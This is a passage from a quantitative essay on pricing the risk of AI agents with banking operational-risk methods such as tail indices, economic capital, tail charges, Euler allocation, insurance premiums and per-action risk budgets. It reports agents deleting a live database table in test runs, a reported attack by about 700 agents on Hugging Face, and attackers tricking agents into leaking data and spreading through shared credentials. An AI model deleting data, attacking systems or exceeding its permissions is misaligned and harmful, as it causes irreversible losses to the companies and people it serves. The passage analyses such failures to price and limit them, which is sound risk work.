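Several of these shape estimates are too close to 1 to show whether the average loss is finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, count three business lines with a shape significantly above 1, while Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, count two. For asset management, Moscadelli had 1,109 losses, but only 107 exceeded the threshold of €235,000. He estimated a shape of 0.85 from those 107, and the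 usual standard error formula gives a range of about 0.5 to 1.2. The average excess over the threshold is β/(1 − ξ), where β is the scale and ξ is the shape. With the fitted scale of €314,000, that is about €2.1 million for a shape of 0.85 and about €6.3 million for a shape of 0.95.

### Choosing the threshold

If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses determine the shape of the tail, and if it is too high, hardly any losses are left to fit. A common rule of thumb is to use the largest 5% of losses, but for a company with 60 losses, that is only three.

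A few extreme losses can also make a fitted distribution match the other losses poorly. *Modeling and estimating skewed and heavy-tailed populations via unsupervised mixture models* (2025) examines internal fraud at the Italian bank UniCredit from 2005 to 2014. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted most of the losses poorly, probably because a few very large ones had pushed up its shape parameter.

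Sometimes no practical threshold is high enough. Dutta and Perry studied bank losses collected in 2004 and found that extreme-value methods often failed on data with many large losses. They preferred the *g-and-h distribution*, a bell curve skewed by an amount g, with its tails stretched by an amount h. Its tail index is 1/h. For whole banks, their values of h ranged from 0.10 to 0.35, so the tail index was between about 3 and 10, well above the 1 needed for a finite average loss.

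The two studies used different data, but Degen and colleagues give another reason they could disagree. They prove that if the true distribution is g-and-h, losses above a threshold approach the generalized Pareto form extremely slowly as the threshold rises. For example, when g = 2 and h = 0.2, which lie within or near the middle of Dutta and Perry's ranges, the true shape is 0.2 (a tail index of 5). But a generalized Pareto tail fitted to the largest 5% of losses would have a shape of about 0.9 (a tail index of about 1.1). Even near the one-in-a-million loss, the shape would still appear to be 0.57. Two analysts could therefore fit the same data about equally well and disagree about whether the average is finite, and the invoice company's 60 losses couldn't settle the question.

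### When the average is infinite

Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, examined what an infinite average loss would mean for banks. One consequence is what they call the "one loss causes ruin problem", in which a single loss can use up all of a bank's capital, however many losses the bank has already survived.

Recording more losses doesn't make their average more reliable either. Suppose losses start at $5,000 and have a tail index of 0.8. The largest of 100 losses is typically around $1.6 million, which adds $16,000 to the average. The largest of 10,000 losses is typically around $500 million, which adds $50,000 to the average. The average keeps rising as the record gets longer, so the company can't use it to estimate expected loss.

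Pooling risks can also make matters worse. Suppose two agents each cause one independent loss per year. With a tail index of 2, the 99% loss is $50,000 for each agent and about $80,000 for both together, less than the $100,000 sum. With a tail index of 0.8, it is about $1.6 million for each and $3.8 million for both together, more than the $3.2 million sum. Either agent could have the ruinous loss, and an ordinary year for the other would offset almost none of it.

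*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) tests this on Moscadelli's six business lines with infinite average losses, assuming the lines are independent. Between the 95% and 99% levels, the value at risk of the pooled losses exceeds the sum of the separate values at risk, and the gap widens toward 99%. Pooling a French insurer's marine losses with the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta also raises the value at risk at most levels up to 98.5%. This second result comes directly from the recorded losses, without a fitted tail.

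Degen and colleagues find that pooling can raise high quantiles even when the average loss is finite, under g-and-h distributions with realistic parameter values. A company that replaces one agent with ten different ones therefore can't assume that it has spread its risk.

### The argument from an upper bound

Cirillo and Taleb reply that no loss is infinite. A loss of $10 billion ruins a bank worth $10 billion, and a larger loss makes no difference to the bank itself. Because losses have an upper bound, their average must be finite. A tail fitted to past losses can imply an infinite average only because the bound is far larger than any recorded loss.

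They therefore bring in the bound separately. If Y is a loss between a minimum L and an upper bound H, they transform it into

> Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

With a minimum of $5,000 and a bound of $10 million, the transformation barely changes a loss of $100,000, which becomes about $100,500. A loss of $5 million becomes $6.9 million, one of $9.9 million becomes $46 million, and one of exactly $10 million becomes infinite. The transformed losses have no upper bound, so an analyst can fit a generalized Pareto tail to them as usual and then reverse the transformation. The resulting tail looks like the usual one for moderate losses but thins out smoothly toward $10 million.

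Applying a bound of €100 billion to Moscadelli's estimates hardly changes the value at risk. For corporate finance, one loss in 100 exceeds about €9.7 million with or without the bound. But the bound makes the expected shortfall finite, and the worst 1% of corporate finance losses average €191 million. Because this average was infinite without the bound, Moscadelli had used the median of the losses beyond the same point, which was €19 million. A bank that relied on the median would be using a figure that half of such losses exceed, some by a factor of 100 or more.

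Cirillo and Taleb also simulated 1,000 losses between $100 and $100 million with a tail index of 0.8. The true average was $5,940. The simple average of the sample was $3,516, while their method came much closer, at $5,922. However, they gave the method the correct upper bound, which a bank wouldn't know. Halving the bound for corporate finance to €50 billion lowers the expected shortfall from €191 million to €166 million. For asset management, where the average would be finite even without a bound, cutting the bound to a tenth lowers the expected shortfall only from €12.8 million to €11.7 million.

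Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models even though they accept that the world's money is finite. They argue that these models often fit the data better, and that a recorded average that keeps growing is useless even if it would eventually stop. They warn that adding a bound can give varying or misleading results. Even without a bound, value at risk stays finite, although expected shortfall does not.

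Some losses in their review resemble an agent's more closely than most bank losses do. Previous studies estimated a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.65 for detected corporate fraud. If the invoice company used 0.65, the single-loss approximation would give a 99.9% yearly loss of about $21 billion. Few companies that save $2 million a year on invoices could lose that much, so the estimate clearly needs some upper bound. The company can't get that bound from the data, but for an agent it can often set one itself.

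### What caps an agent's loss

Suppose the invoice company's bank refuses to let the agent pay more than $1 million at once. If every harmful payment that would have been larger costs exactly $1 million, the results change as follows:

| Tail index a | Expected yearly loss without limit | With limit | 99.9% yearly loss without limit | With limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | $0.5 million | $0.39 million | $13.8 million | about $2 million |
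| 1.1 | $1.1 million | $0.51 million | $40.6 million | about $2.5 million |
| 0.8 | infinite | $1.04 million | $1.2 billion | several million dollars |

The single-loss approximation no longer works here, since a yearly loss well above $1 million now requires several harmful payments. More importantly, the company no longer needs to know whether a is 1.25 or 1.1, which would have taken over 13 years to find out. The figures may somewhat overstate the losses because the bank would reject an oversized payment and the company might then lose nothing, although a fraudster who knows the limit can ask for $999,000 instead.

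Even with a limit on each payment, the agent can pay out a large total by making many payments. The account balance caps that total if the agent can't borrow or move money in from elsewhere. If the account holds $3 million and a person has to approve every refill, the agent can't pay out more than $3 million between approvals. This holds even when many payments go wrong for the same reason, a case the simulation excludes and a later section covers.

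For data, the corresponding limit is the number of records the agent can access. At $50 a record, as before, access to 2,000 records caps the loss at $100,000, and access to two million caps it at $100 million. Most agents that answer one customer at a time need only that customer's record.

A cap also has to be one the agent can't bypass. The company should therefore estimate the largest possible loss from every permission the agent could obtain, such as those granted by the token at PocketOS, not just those it needs for the task.

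Legal liability is harder to cap. After a data leak, courts and regulators decide what the company owes, and the amount can far exceed both the agent's payment limit and the $50 a record that the company assumed. Trading losses are also hard to cap, because a position bought with borrowed money can lose more than the account held. The company's own value still limits what its owners can lose, as Cirillo and Taleb point out for banks. But they leave out any further losses to others, such as customers whose medical records leak and who are still harmed if the company goes bankrupt.

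The company should therefore model capped and uncapped losses separately. Suppose the agent's payments are capped at $1 million each and their losses have a tail index of 1.1, so the expected loss is $510,000 a year and the 99.9% yearly loss is about $2.5 million. Suppose the agent also causes a data leak once every five years on average, and each leak costs at least $50,000, with the same tail index and no cap. The expected loss from leaks is only $110,000 a year, about a fifth of the expected loss from payments, but the 99.9% yearly loss from leaks is about $6.2 million, more than twice the figure for payments.

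## Turning the loss estimate into a charge on productivity

The invoice company now has an expected yearly loss and a 99.9% yearly loss for each tail index. It can subtract the expected loss from the agent's output like any other cost. Subtracting the whole 99.9% loss every year would make no sense, because yearly losses exceed that amount only once in 1,000 years on average. But ignoring it would treat an agent that could ruin the company the same as one that can't. Banks hold money against the large loss and charge each business for the use of that money.

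### How banks charge a business for risk

A bank that expects to lose $5 million a year on payment errors treats the $5 million as a running cost. It also holds *economic capital*, the money it estimates it would need to survive an extremely bad year. Shareholders supply this money and want a return on it, so a business that ties up more capital has to earn more.

*Risk-adjusted return on capital* (RAROC) shows whether it does. *Economic capital* traces the measure to Bankers Trust, a US bank that introduced it in the 1970s to compare its business units:

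> RAROC = (revenue − running costs − expected loss + income from capital) / economic capital

Income from capital is what the bank earns by investing its capital safely. In an example from Treasury Today, a company has revenue of $16,434 million, expenses of $15,615 million, an expected loss of $221 million and $66 million of income from its capital of $8,623 million. That leaves $664 million, so its RAROC is 664/8,623, or about 8%. If shareholders want 10%, the company is not earning enough, even though it makes a profit.

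The consulting firm McKinsey names a companion measure to RAROC, economic value added, which subtracts the cost of capital from profit instead of dividing profit by capital. Subtraction suits a productivity figure better because the result is in dollars. A small agent that earns $10,000 on $20,000 of capital has a RAROC of 50%, while a large one that earns $1.5 million on $10 million has a RAROC of 15%. If capital costs 10% a year, the economic value added is $8,000 for the small agent and $500,000 for the large one.

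### The charge in the invoice example

The tail charge for the invoice agent is

> tail charge = cost of capital × (99.9% yearly loss − expected yearly loss)

The formula leaves out the expected loss because the company has already subtracted it. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, calls the remaining gap the unexpected loss. Suppose capital costs 10% a year, for example because investors want 14% and the money earns 4% while it sits in reserve. With savings of $2 million a year after running and review costs, the results are:

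| Tail index | Expected loss | Capital | Tail charge | Risk-adjusted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.20 million | $0.5 million | $0.05 million | $1.75 million |
| 1.25 | $0.50 million | $13.3 million | $1.33 million | $0.17 million |
| 1.1 | $1.10 million | $39.5 million | $3.95 million | −$3.05 million |

The agent makes 20 harmful payments a year in every row. At a tail index of 2, it keeps almost all of its measured productivity. At 1.25 it barely breaks even, and at 1.1 the company would be better off without it. Subtracting only the expected loss would have left a gain of $0.9 million even in the worst row.

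Before the cost of capital, the agent's return on capital is about 355%, 11% and 2% in the three rows. The $39.5 million in the last row may be more than the company is worth. If so, the company can't hold that much capital and needs to limit what the agent can do.

### Reporting a range

The company doesn't know which row of the table applies to it. Based on its 60 recorded losses, the 95% confidence interval for the tail index is 0.95 to 1.59. The agent's risk-adjusted output is about $1.5 million if the index is 1.59, but at 0.95 the expected loss is infinite and the output has no finite value. Even across the 50% confidence interval, about 1.14 to 1.36, risk-adjusted output ranges from -$1.8 million to $0.9 million.

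A single figure of $0.17 million would hide all of this. A fairer report might read:

- Savings after running and review costs: $2 million
- After expected loss, at the best estimate of the tail index: $1.5 million
- After the tail charge: $0.17 million, with a 50% range from −$1.8 million to $0.9 million
- Tail index below which the agent loses money: about 1.23

The last line may be the most useful, because a manager can compare 1.23 with any other evidence about the tail. The best estimate, 1.25, is so close to 1.23 that the company can't tell whether its agent makes or loses money.

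The $1 million limit on each payment makes the range much narrower. Risk-adjusted output is roughly $1.6 million at a tail index of 1.59 and about $1 million at 0.95, so the company can be fairly confident that the agent is worth having.

### When a careful agent overtakes a fast one

Suppose the company can also choose a more careful agent. It checks more and sends more questions to staff, so it saves only $1.5 million a year, but it makes five harmful payments a year instead of 20. Loss sizes follow the same distribution.

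| | Fast agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Savings after running and review costs | $2.00 million | $1.50 million |
| After expected loss, tail index 1.25 | $1.50 million | $1.38 million |
| After tail charge, tail index 1.25 | $0.17 million | $0.93 million |
| After tail charge, tail index 2 | $1.75 million | $1.42 million |
| After tail charge, tail index 1.1 | −$3.05 million | $0.10 million |

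With a tail index of 1.25, the fast agent is still ahead after subtracting the expected loss, but the careful agent moves ahead once the tail charge is included. The careful agent wins whenever the tail index is below about 1.45, so the company needs much less information to choose between the agents than to value either one. The careful agent is ahead over most of the 95% confidence range, and it also loses less if the company turns out to be wrong.

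The Basel Committee's *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009) says that banks developed economic capital to allocate capital and judge performance, which mostly requires measuring risks relative to one another. Banks later used it to decide how much capital they need in total, which requires the absolute level to be right. The Committee found that methods for checking the models were weak at testing absolute accuracy and accuracy in the tail. A tail charge for an agent is probably also more reliable for comparisons like this one than as an absolute measure of risk.

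### VaR or expected shortfall, and the cost of capital

The 99.9% loss is a value at risk, so it doesn't measure how large losses are in the worst 0.1% of years. Suppose an agent has one chance in 2,000 each year of losing $100 million and no other losses. Its 99.9% loss is zero, so it would pay only its expected loss of $50,000 a year and no tail charge. Its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years, is $50 million, which would mean a tail charge of about $5 million a year.

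Expected shortfall reflects the danger but depends on losses far larger than any on record. For the invoice agent with a tail index of 1.25, the average loss in the worst 0.1% of years is about $69 million, five times the 99.9% loss. A charge based on that average would turn the gain of $0.17 million into a loss of over $5 million. The average loss in the worst 1% of years is only about $11 million, and a charge based on it would leave a gain of roughly $0.5 million.

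The Basel Committee found no single measure that banks should prefer. For agents, expected shortfall seems better where a hard limit caps the loss, because the shortfall is then finite and the company knows roughly how bad the worst cases are. Without a cap, the 99.9% loss is easier to estimate, but the company should also state the largest loss it can imagine.

The cost of capital matters about as much. With a tail index of 1.25, the agent gains $0.84 million at a 5% cost of capital, gains $0.17 million at 10% and loses $0.5 million at 15%. It breaks even at about 11%. A company that compares two agents has to use the same rate for both, or the choice of rate could decide the result.

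### Dividing a joint charge among agents

A company with several agents needs less capital to cover them together than to cover each one separately, if their bad years seldom coincide. It then has to decide how to share the saving.

Suppose next year has 1,000 equally likely versions. The payment agent loses $10 million in ten of them, and the support agent loses $8 million in ten, including two in which the payment agent also fails. Otherwise neither loses anything. The ten worst versions for the company are the two in which both agents fail and the other eight in which the payment agent fails. The total loss in these ten is $116 million, so the expected shortfall at 1% is $11.6 million. Calculated separately, the agents' expected shortfalls are $10 million and $8 million, or $18 million in total.

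*Euler allocation* sets each agent's share to its average loss in the company's ten worst versions. The payment agent loses $10 million in each of the ten, so its share is $10 million. The support agent loses $8 million in each of two, so its share is $1.6 million. The shares add up to exactly $11.6 million. The company then subtracts each agent's expected loss, $100,000 for the payment agent and $80,000 for the support agent, and applies the 10% rate. The resulting tail charges are $990,000 a year for the payment agent and $152,000 for the support agent.

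A simpler method charges each agent the amount by which total capital would fall if that agent were removed. This gives $3.6 million for the payment agent and $1.6 million for the support agent, which leaves more than half of the $11.6 million unallocated. Tasche proves that these charges cannot add up to more than the total when the risk measure rewards diversification, as expected shortfall does.

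Tasche also shows that Euler shares are the only ones that always correctly indicate whether using an agent slightly more would raise the company's overall return. Suppose the payment agent earns $2 million a year after expected losses and the support agent earns $0.8 million. The company's return on its $11.6 million of capital is about 24%. Measured against their Euler shares, the payment agent returns 20% and the support agent 50%, so using the support agent slightly more would raise the overall return. Measured against their separate capital needs, the support agent would return only 10% and would look like the one to cut.

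The result holds only for small changes, though. If the company doubled the support agent's work and its losses doubled too, the overall return would fall to 20%. Companies often expand agents by running more copies, which can double the work in one step.

An agent's share can also jump for reasons its manager can't control. If the payment agent's bad loss fell from $10 million to $7 million, the company's worst years would become those in which the support agent fails. The support agent's share would rise from $1.6 million to $8 million, although nothing about it had changed. Tasche cites earlier findings that estimated shares are very volatile, and a criticism that Euler allocation fits poorly with the way large institutions delegate risk management. Both problems would probably be severe for agents whose losses are this rare. Averaging the shares over several plausible models would make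 them steadier.

A company can also divide the charge more finely. *Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers for capital allocation under copula-dependent risk models* (2014) applies Euler allocation to a bank's business units and to the event types within each unit. Allocating capital to the units and then to their event types gives the same result as allocating it directly to every event type. For an agent, the event types might be wrong payments, data leaks and deletions.

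Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, divide a probability instead of a sum of money. If a company accepts a 1% chance that either of two chained agents exceeds some loss, it can allow one agent a 0.7% chance and the other 0.3%, because the combined chance can't exceed the sum of the two. Their algorithm searches for the best chain and split. It uses the largest loss that any one agent causes, not the total, so it suits setting limits better than dividing a charge in dollars. They tested it on game-like control tasks with agents that had learned by trial and error.

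### Charging by the year or by the action

With a tail index of 1.25, the invoice agent's expected loss and tail charge add up to $1.83 million a year, or $1.83 per invoice. This flat charge is enough to judge the agent as a whole, but it gives no reason to treat a $900,000 payment to a new account differently from a $90 phone bill.

The company should calculate the tail loss for the whole year and then divide it among actions, with larger shares for riskier ones. Adding up tail losses calculated separately for each invoice gives the wrong total. One payment in 50,000 is harmful, which is less than 0.1%, so the 99.9% loss on any one invoice is zero. The sum for a million invoices is also zero, but the 99.9% loss for the year is $13.8 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, overstates the total instead. It is $500 per invoice, which adds up to $500 million,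 about seven times the expected shortfall for the year.

### Premiums per episode

Xu and colleagues calculate their premium for single episodes. For the coding agent that ran a migration on a live database, they set θ, the loading on the expected loss, at 5% and λ, the weight on CVaR₉₅, at 0.3. The expected loss was $6,453 and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases about $18,327. With a $50 administrative fee, the premium is

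> 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

Few companies would pay $12,324 to automate one repair, so the premium mainly tells them to add a check before the migration.

The formula works less well for very rare losses. When an episode has less than a 5% chance of any loss, the worst 5% of cases include every loss, so CVaR₉₅ is 20 times the expected loss, however heavy the tail. For the invoice agent with a tail index of 1.25, the expected loss is $0.50 per invoice and CVaR₉₅ is $10. Even without the fee, the premium would be about $3.53, more than the $2 the agent saves. The premium would be the same for an agent with the same expected loss and a hard cap of $50,000 on each loss. The tail term would be more informative if the insurer applied it to the total loss for the year.

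Xu and colleagues tested their pricing on 25,000 synthetic episodes. A flat price per product differed from an episode's expected loss by $17,700 on average, while a price based on the customer, task and log differed by $569. But they generated the logs from the true failure probabilities, as in their test of the irreversibility scores, so a good result was likely. They also assumed the severities.

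They also used 1,000 logs of real actions by coding agents, but assumed the customers, the assets at stake and the dollar losses. Experts accepted 295 of 300 economic labels unchanged, which supports the reasoning behind the labels but can't confirm the dollar amounts.

On the real logs, better pricing left the average loss in the worst 5% of cases unchanged. A premium changes who pays for a deleted database, but the agent still deletes it. Checks before risky actions did lower the losses:

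| Control on 1,000 real coding logs | Share of episodes checked | Average loss in worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing only | 0% | about $11,000 |
| Check whenever the agent uses a dangerous kind of tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Check when a panel of AI models advises it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| Check when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last rule reduced the tail by 72% with the fewest checks. That figure also depends on an assumption about the share of losses a check prevents, so it is not a forecast for any real company. The ranking of the rules is more believable, since a rule that weighs savings against costs should waste fewer checks than a list of dangerous tools.

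The weight on the tail, λ, also matters for whoever bears the risk. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, premiums covered the insurer's claims and costs in only 23.8% of cases with λ at 0.3, compared with 79.8% with λ at 1. But with λ at 1, only 51.5% of synthetic episodes were still worth automating without checks, and 67.5% with the best choice of checks. *Insuring Algorithmic Operations* (2026) also adds surcharges for tail risk to an expected loss based on a model's error rates.

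### A toll and a budget for each action

Chen calculates the toll, an action's risk minus that of its safe default, with this measure of risk:

> risk = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss))

A larger γ penalizes large losses more. Suppose one payment has a 1-in-50,000 chance of losing $5,000 and another has a 1-in-10-million chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss is 10 cents in both cases. With γ at 1/100,000, the risk measure is about 10 cents for the $5,000 loss but $220 for the $1 million loss. With γ at 1/1,000,000, it is only 17 cents for the $1 million loss. The choice of γ can therefore affect the result more than anything the company knows about its agent. The measure is also infinite for an uncapped Pareto loss at every tail index, so it can price only losses with a cap or a much lighter tail.

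Chen prefers this measure to CVaR partly because CVaR can rank plans inconsistently over time. An agent that recalculates CVaR at each step may prefer one plan now while knowing that it will prefer another after the next step, whatever happens. Chen avoids this by working backward from the end of the period, one step at a time.

The tolls come out of a fixed budget:

1. Before an action, the system estimates a cautious upper limit on its toll.
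2. If the limit fits within the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and the budget shrinks by that amount.
3. If not, the system blocks the action, takes the safe default or asks a person.

If the upper limits are all correct, the true tolls of the permitted actions can't exceed the starting budget. Chen doesn't claim that tolls make an agent's behavior safer overall. The agent may, for example, stop working because it has no safer alternative to an action with a high toll.

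*Insuring Every Action* applies the budget in four settings: a database, simulated customer refunds, and published logs of agents handling retail and airline requests. The budget is measured in reserve units, which are not market prices. Releasing half of the agents' authority, weighted by how risky the actions were, took 289 units for refunds, 576 for retail, 1,014 for airlines and 6,457 for the database. The 22-fold difference between refunds and the database comes mostly from irreversible actions such as deleting a database table.

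The refund simulation shows what a larger budget buys:

| Budget | Authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A fixed rule that limited only action size released 75% of authority and left an average loss of $287, almost twice the loss at a budget of 700. The simulation has just five scenarios with assigned losses, but it suggests that a budget can remove a few dangerous actions and keep most of the useful ones.

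*Insuring Every Action* also gave GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini two tasks on a live test database. Without controls, the losses under the experiment's rules were $1,350 on one task and $700 on the other. With a budget of 500, none of the 30 runs ended in a loss, which was nearly guaranteed because deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,359. With a budget of 6,500, each GPT model deleted the table in all five of its runs, and DeepSeek did so in two of five. A budget that covers the reserve for a ruinous action does not prevent that action, so the agent's own error rate still matters.

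The budget would be hard to use for a million invoices. *Insuring Every Action* divides a 5% chance of underestimating a loss evenly among all actions, so each of a million payments is allowed a 1 in 20 million chance. Harm is far more likely than that, at one payment in 50,000, so the reserve for each payment would have to cover nearly everything it could lose. A run of 1,000 payments has only a 2% chance of any harm, so the same rule would allow a reserve of zero. The method seems better suited to agents that take a few dangerous actions than to agents that take millions of routine ones.

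### When human review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile when it lowers expected losses and the tail charge by more than the reviewer's time costs. Xu and colleagues assume $20 per review for simple lookups, $45 for customer support, $80 for coding and $220 for finance, based on wages and the minutes needed. In their database case, the migration alone added about $4,900 to the expected loss. An $80 review would pay for itself if it prevented 2% of that loss.

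The invoice company's decision is closer. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten harmful payments, regardless of size, and costs $2 per invoice. With a tail index of 1.25, reviewing every invoice would lower the expected loss by $0.45 per invoice and the tail charge by about $1.12. The total benefit, about $1.57, is less than the $2 cost of review, so the company shouldn't review every invoice.

But suppose nearly all of the 20 harmful payments occur among the 20,000 invoices on which a supplier has changed its bank details. The company could phone the supplier about each of these invoices at $10 a call, or $200,000 a year. If the calls catch nine in ten harmful payments, the expected loss and tail charge together fall from $1.83 million to about $0.26 million. After the cost of the calls, the agent's risk-adjusted output rises from $0.17 million to about $1.54 million.

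The tail charge also raises the value of each call from about $22.50, the expected losses it saves, to about $78. A manager who considered only expected losses would reject a $50 call that is worth making.

### A charge in a year without a large loss

Managers may object that the charge penalizes the agent for losses that never happened. With a tail index of 1.25, no single harmful payment costs more than $1 million in about 97 years out of 100. In those years the agent loses about $370,000 on average and the accounts show a gain of $1.63 million, but the risk-adjusted output would be only $0.17 million.

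The right figure depends partly on its purpose. According to *Economic capital*, banks use the expected return in RAROC when they look ahead and the actual return when they look back. The invoice company would use the $0.17 million to decide whether to keep the agent. To judge the past year, it would replace the expected loss with the actual loss of $370,000 but keep the tail charge, because the capital was at risk all year. The result is about $0.3 million in an ordinary year and about −$9.3 million in a year with $10 million of losses. Subtracting both the expected and the actual loss would count the same risk twice.

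Without a tail charge, a manager whose bonus depends on the yearly accounts would be rewarded 97 times in 100 for running a risk that the company pays for in the other three. The manager may also have left by the time the large loss occurs.

The objection is still partly right. Over many years the agent's losses would average $0.5 million a year, and the additional tail charge of $1.33 million is a price for bearing risk, not a forecast of losses. A corporation that could easily absorb a loss of $13.8 million might reasonably use a rate well below 10%, and at a rate of zero the agent would be worth $1.5 million a year. A company worth $5 million can't absorb such a loss whatever rate it uses. Limiting the agent's payments might save the company, but entering a charge in its accounts would not.

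## Simultaneous failures and harms that cannot be undone

The calculations so far assume that the invoice agent's harmful payments happen for unrelated reasons, and that money can make up for each one. Neither is always true. A faulty model update can send hundreds of payments astray in one morning, so the company needs far more capital than its simulation suggests. If a medical history leaks, capital can pay the company's bills but can't make the history secret again.

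### Why more agents do not average out a shared failure

Pooling can fail even for independent losses if their average is infinite. It also fails for losses with a finite average if they share a cause. Xu and colleagues use a model in which a common shock, such as a bad update to the AI model behind every agent, happens with probability q in a given period, here a year. Each agent's loss averages m₀ in a year without a shock and m₁ in a year with one. Within either kind of year, the agents' losses are independent.

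With enough agents, the independent ups and downs cancel out. The average loss per agent then comes close to m₀ in an ordinary year and m₁ in a shock year. Over all years its mean is m₀ + q(m₁ − m₀), so it misses that mean by q(m₁ − m₀) in ordinary years and by (1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) in shock years. The variance is the average squared miss:

> (1 − q) × q²(m₁ − m₀)² + q × (1 − q)²(m₁ − m₀)² = q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

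The number of agents does not appear in the result, so adding agents can't push the variance below this amount.

Suppose an agent loses $1,000 on average in an ordinary year and $101,000 in a shock year, and a shock comes once in 100 years. The variance then tends to 0.01 × 0.99 × 100,000², or 99 million. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about $9,950. If each agent's own losses also vary with a standard deviation of $10,000, the average loss per agent varies as follows:

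| Number of agents | Standard deviation without shocks | With shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $14,100 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $9,950 |

The effect on the tail charge is larger still. Ignoring ordinary variation, if each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of the extra $100,000 loss, more than five fail in fewer than one year in 1,000, so the 99.9% yearly loss is about $0.6 million. If all 100 fail together, it is $10.1 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year in both cases, but at a 10% cost of capital the tail charge is $40,000 in the first case and $990,000 in the second. Adding up 100 separately calculated charges would give the right total for agents that always fail together. It is a mistake to give agents a diversification discount when they share a cause of failure.

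Real agents probably fall somewhere between failing independently and failing all at once. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a single agent needed $2,245 to cover its 99% loss. The amount per agent fell to $153 in a group of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 in a group of 256 that shared a model. They write that a shared model earns "essentially no diversification credit", but the $782 is still about 65% less than a single agent needed.

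The invoice company has only one agent system, but its million payments a year share a model too. With a $1 million limit on each payment and a tail index of 1.25, its 20 harmful payments cost an average of $19,500 each, and the 99.9% yearly loss is about $2 million. Suppose that once in 100 years a faulty update misdirects 1,000 payments before anyone notices. Those payments would cost nearly $20 million, raising the 99.9% yearly loss to at least that much and the tail charge to about $2 million, which would cancel the agent's entire savings. The $3 million account balance described earlier would cap the loss at $3 million and the tail charge at about $0.3 million. The limit on single payments can't do this because it doesn't restrict their total.

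The probability of a shock is also hard to estimate, partly because it may depend on what other companies do. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms whose agents rely on the same software service. Each incident that a misbehaving agent causes has a small chance of disrupting the service for everyone. If that chance is one in 10,000, the probability of at least one shared loss in a year is about 1% with 100 incidents and 9.5% with 1,000. A company's risk of a shock could therefore grow even if its own agent's behavior doesn't change.

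Failures can also spread between agents that share tools or passwords. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an outbreak stays small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If that average is 1.5, an outbreak can reach about 58% of the agents. Splitting the agents into ten groups that share no tools or passwords limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 6% of all agents, but an attacker who gets into all ten groups can still reach 58%.

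Large numbers of agents have already done harm together. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that a METR review found the agents attacked Hugging Face over six days in July 2026.

### Whether different models fail separately

A company could use models from several developers so that one outage or faulty update doesn't affect every agent. This should work well because such failures usually start at one developer, but it works less well against mistakes the models have in common.

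In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would choose the same one more than a third of the time. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second model may therefore become less useful as a check on the first.

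Models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Those figures probably overstate how alike the models are. If two unrelated forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by the same amount.

Choosing models that differ from each other helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how poorly their answers compress together. They picked groups of five models that differed most by this measure and had each group vote on answers. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. Neither this study nor the other two tested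 agents that use tools, so they don't measure how often two agents would make the same harmful payment.

The invoice company could find out by running a second model on the same invoices. Suppose each model errs on one invoice in 50,000, and the company pays only when they agree. If their errors were independent, both would err on the same invoice about once in 2,500 years. But if they share one error in five, and make the same mistake each time, four harmful payments a year will still get through, compared with 20 when using one model.

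Insurance may not cover simultaneous failures. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, and they advise insurers to exclude losses from a provider's failure for now. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, catalogued 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no public product that covers simultaneous claims from many customers after one provider's failure. A company that wants to insure its agents should therefore check whether it or the insurer would bear the loss from a bad update.

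### When an attack worsens everything at once

An attack can also raise a single agent's expected harm by increasing more than one of its factors at once: the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its reach. An attacker who tricks an agent into leaking data makes a leak more likely, and may also delete the logs that would reveal it and gain access to more records.

The agent in the earlier example had about a 1% chance of a leak, cost $30 per record and could reach 2,000 records, for an expected harm of $600 an episode. Suppose those figures are close to the averages over two kinds of episode:

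| | Ordinary episodes (99%) | Attacked episodes (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a leak | 0.6% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Cost per record | $30 | $45 | $30 |
| Records within reach | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,180 |
| Expected harm | $360 | $360,000 | $3,956 |

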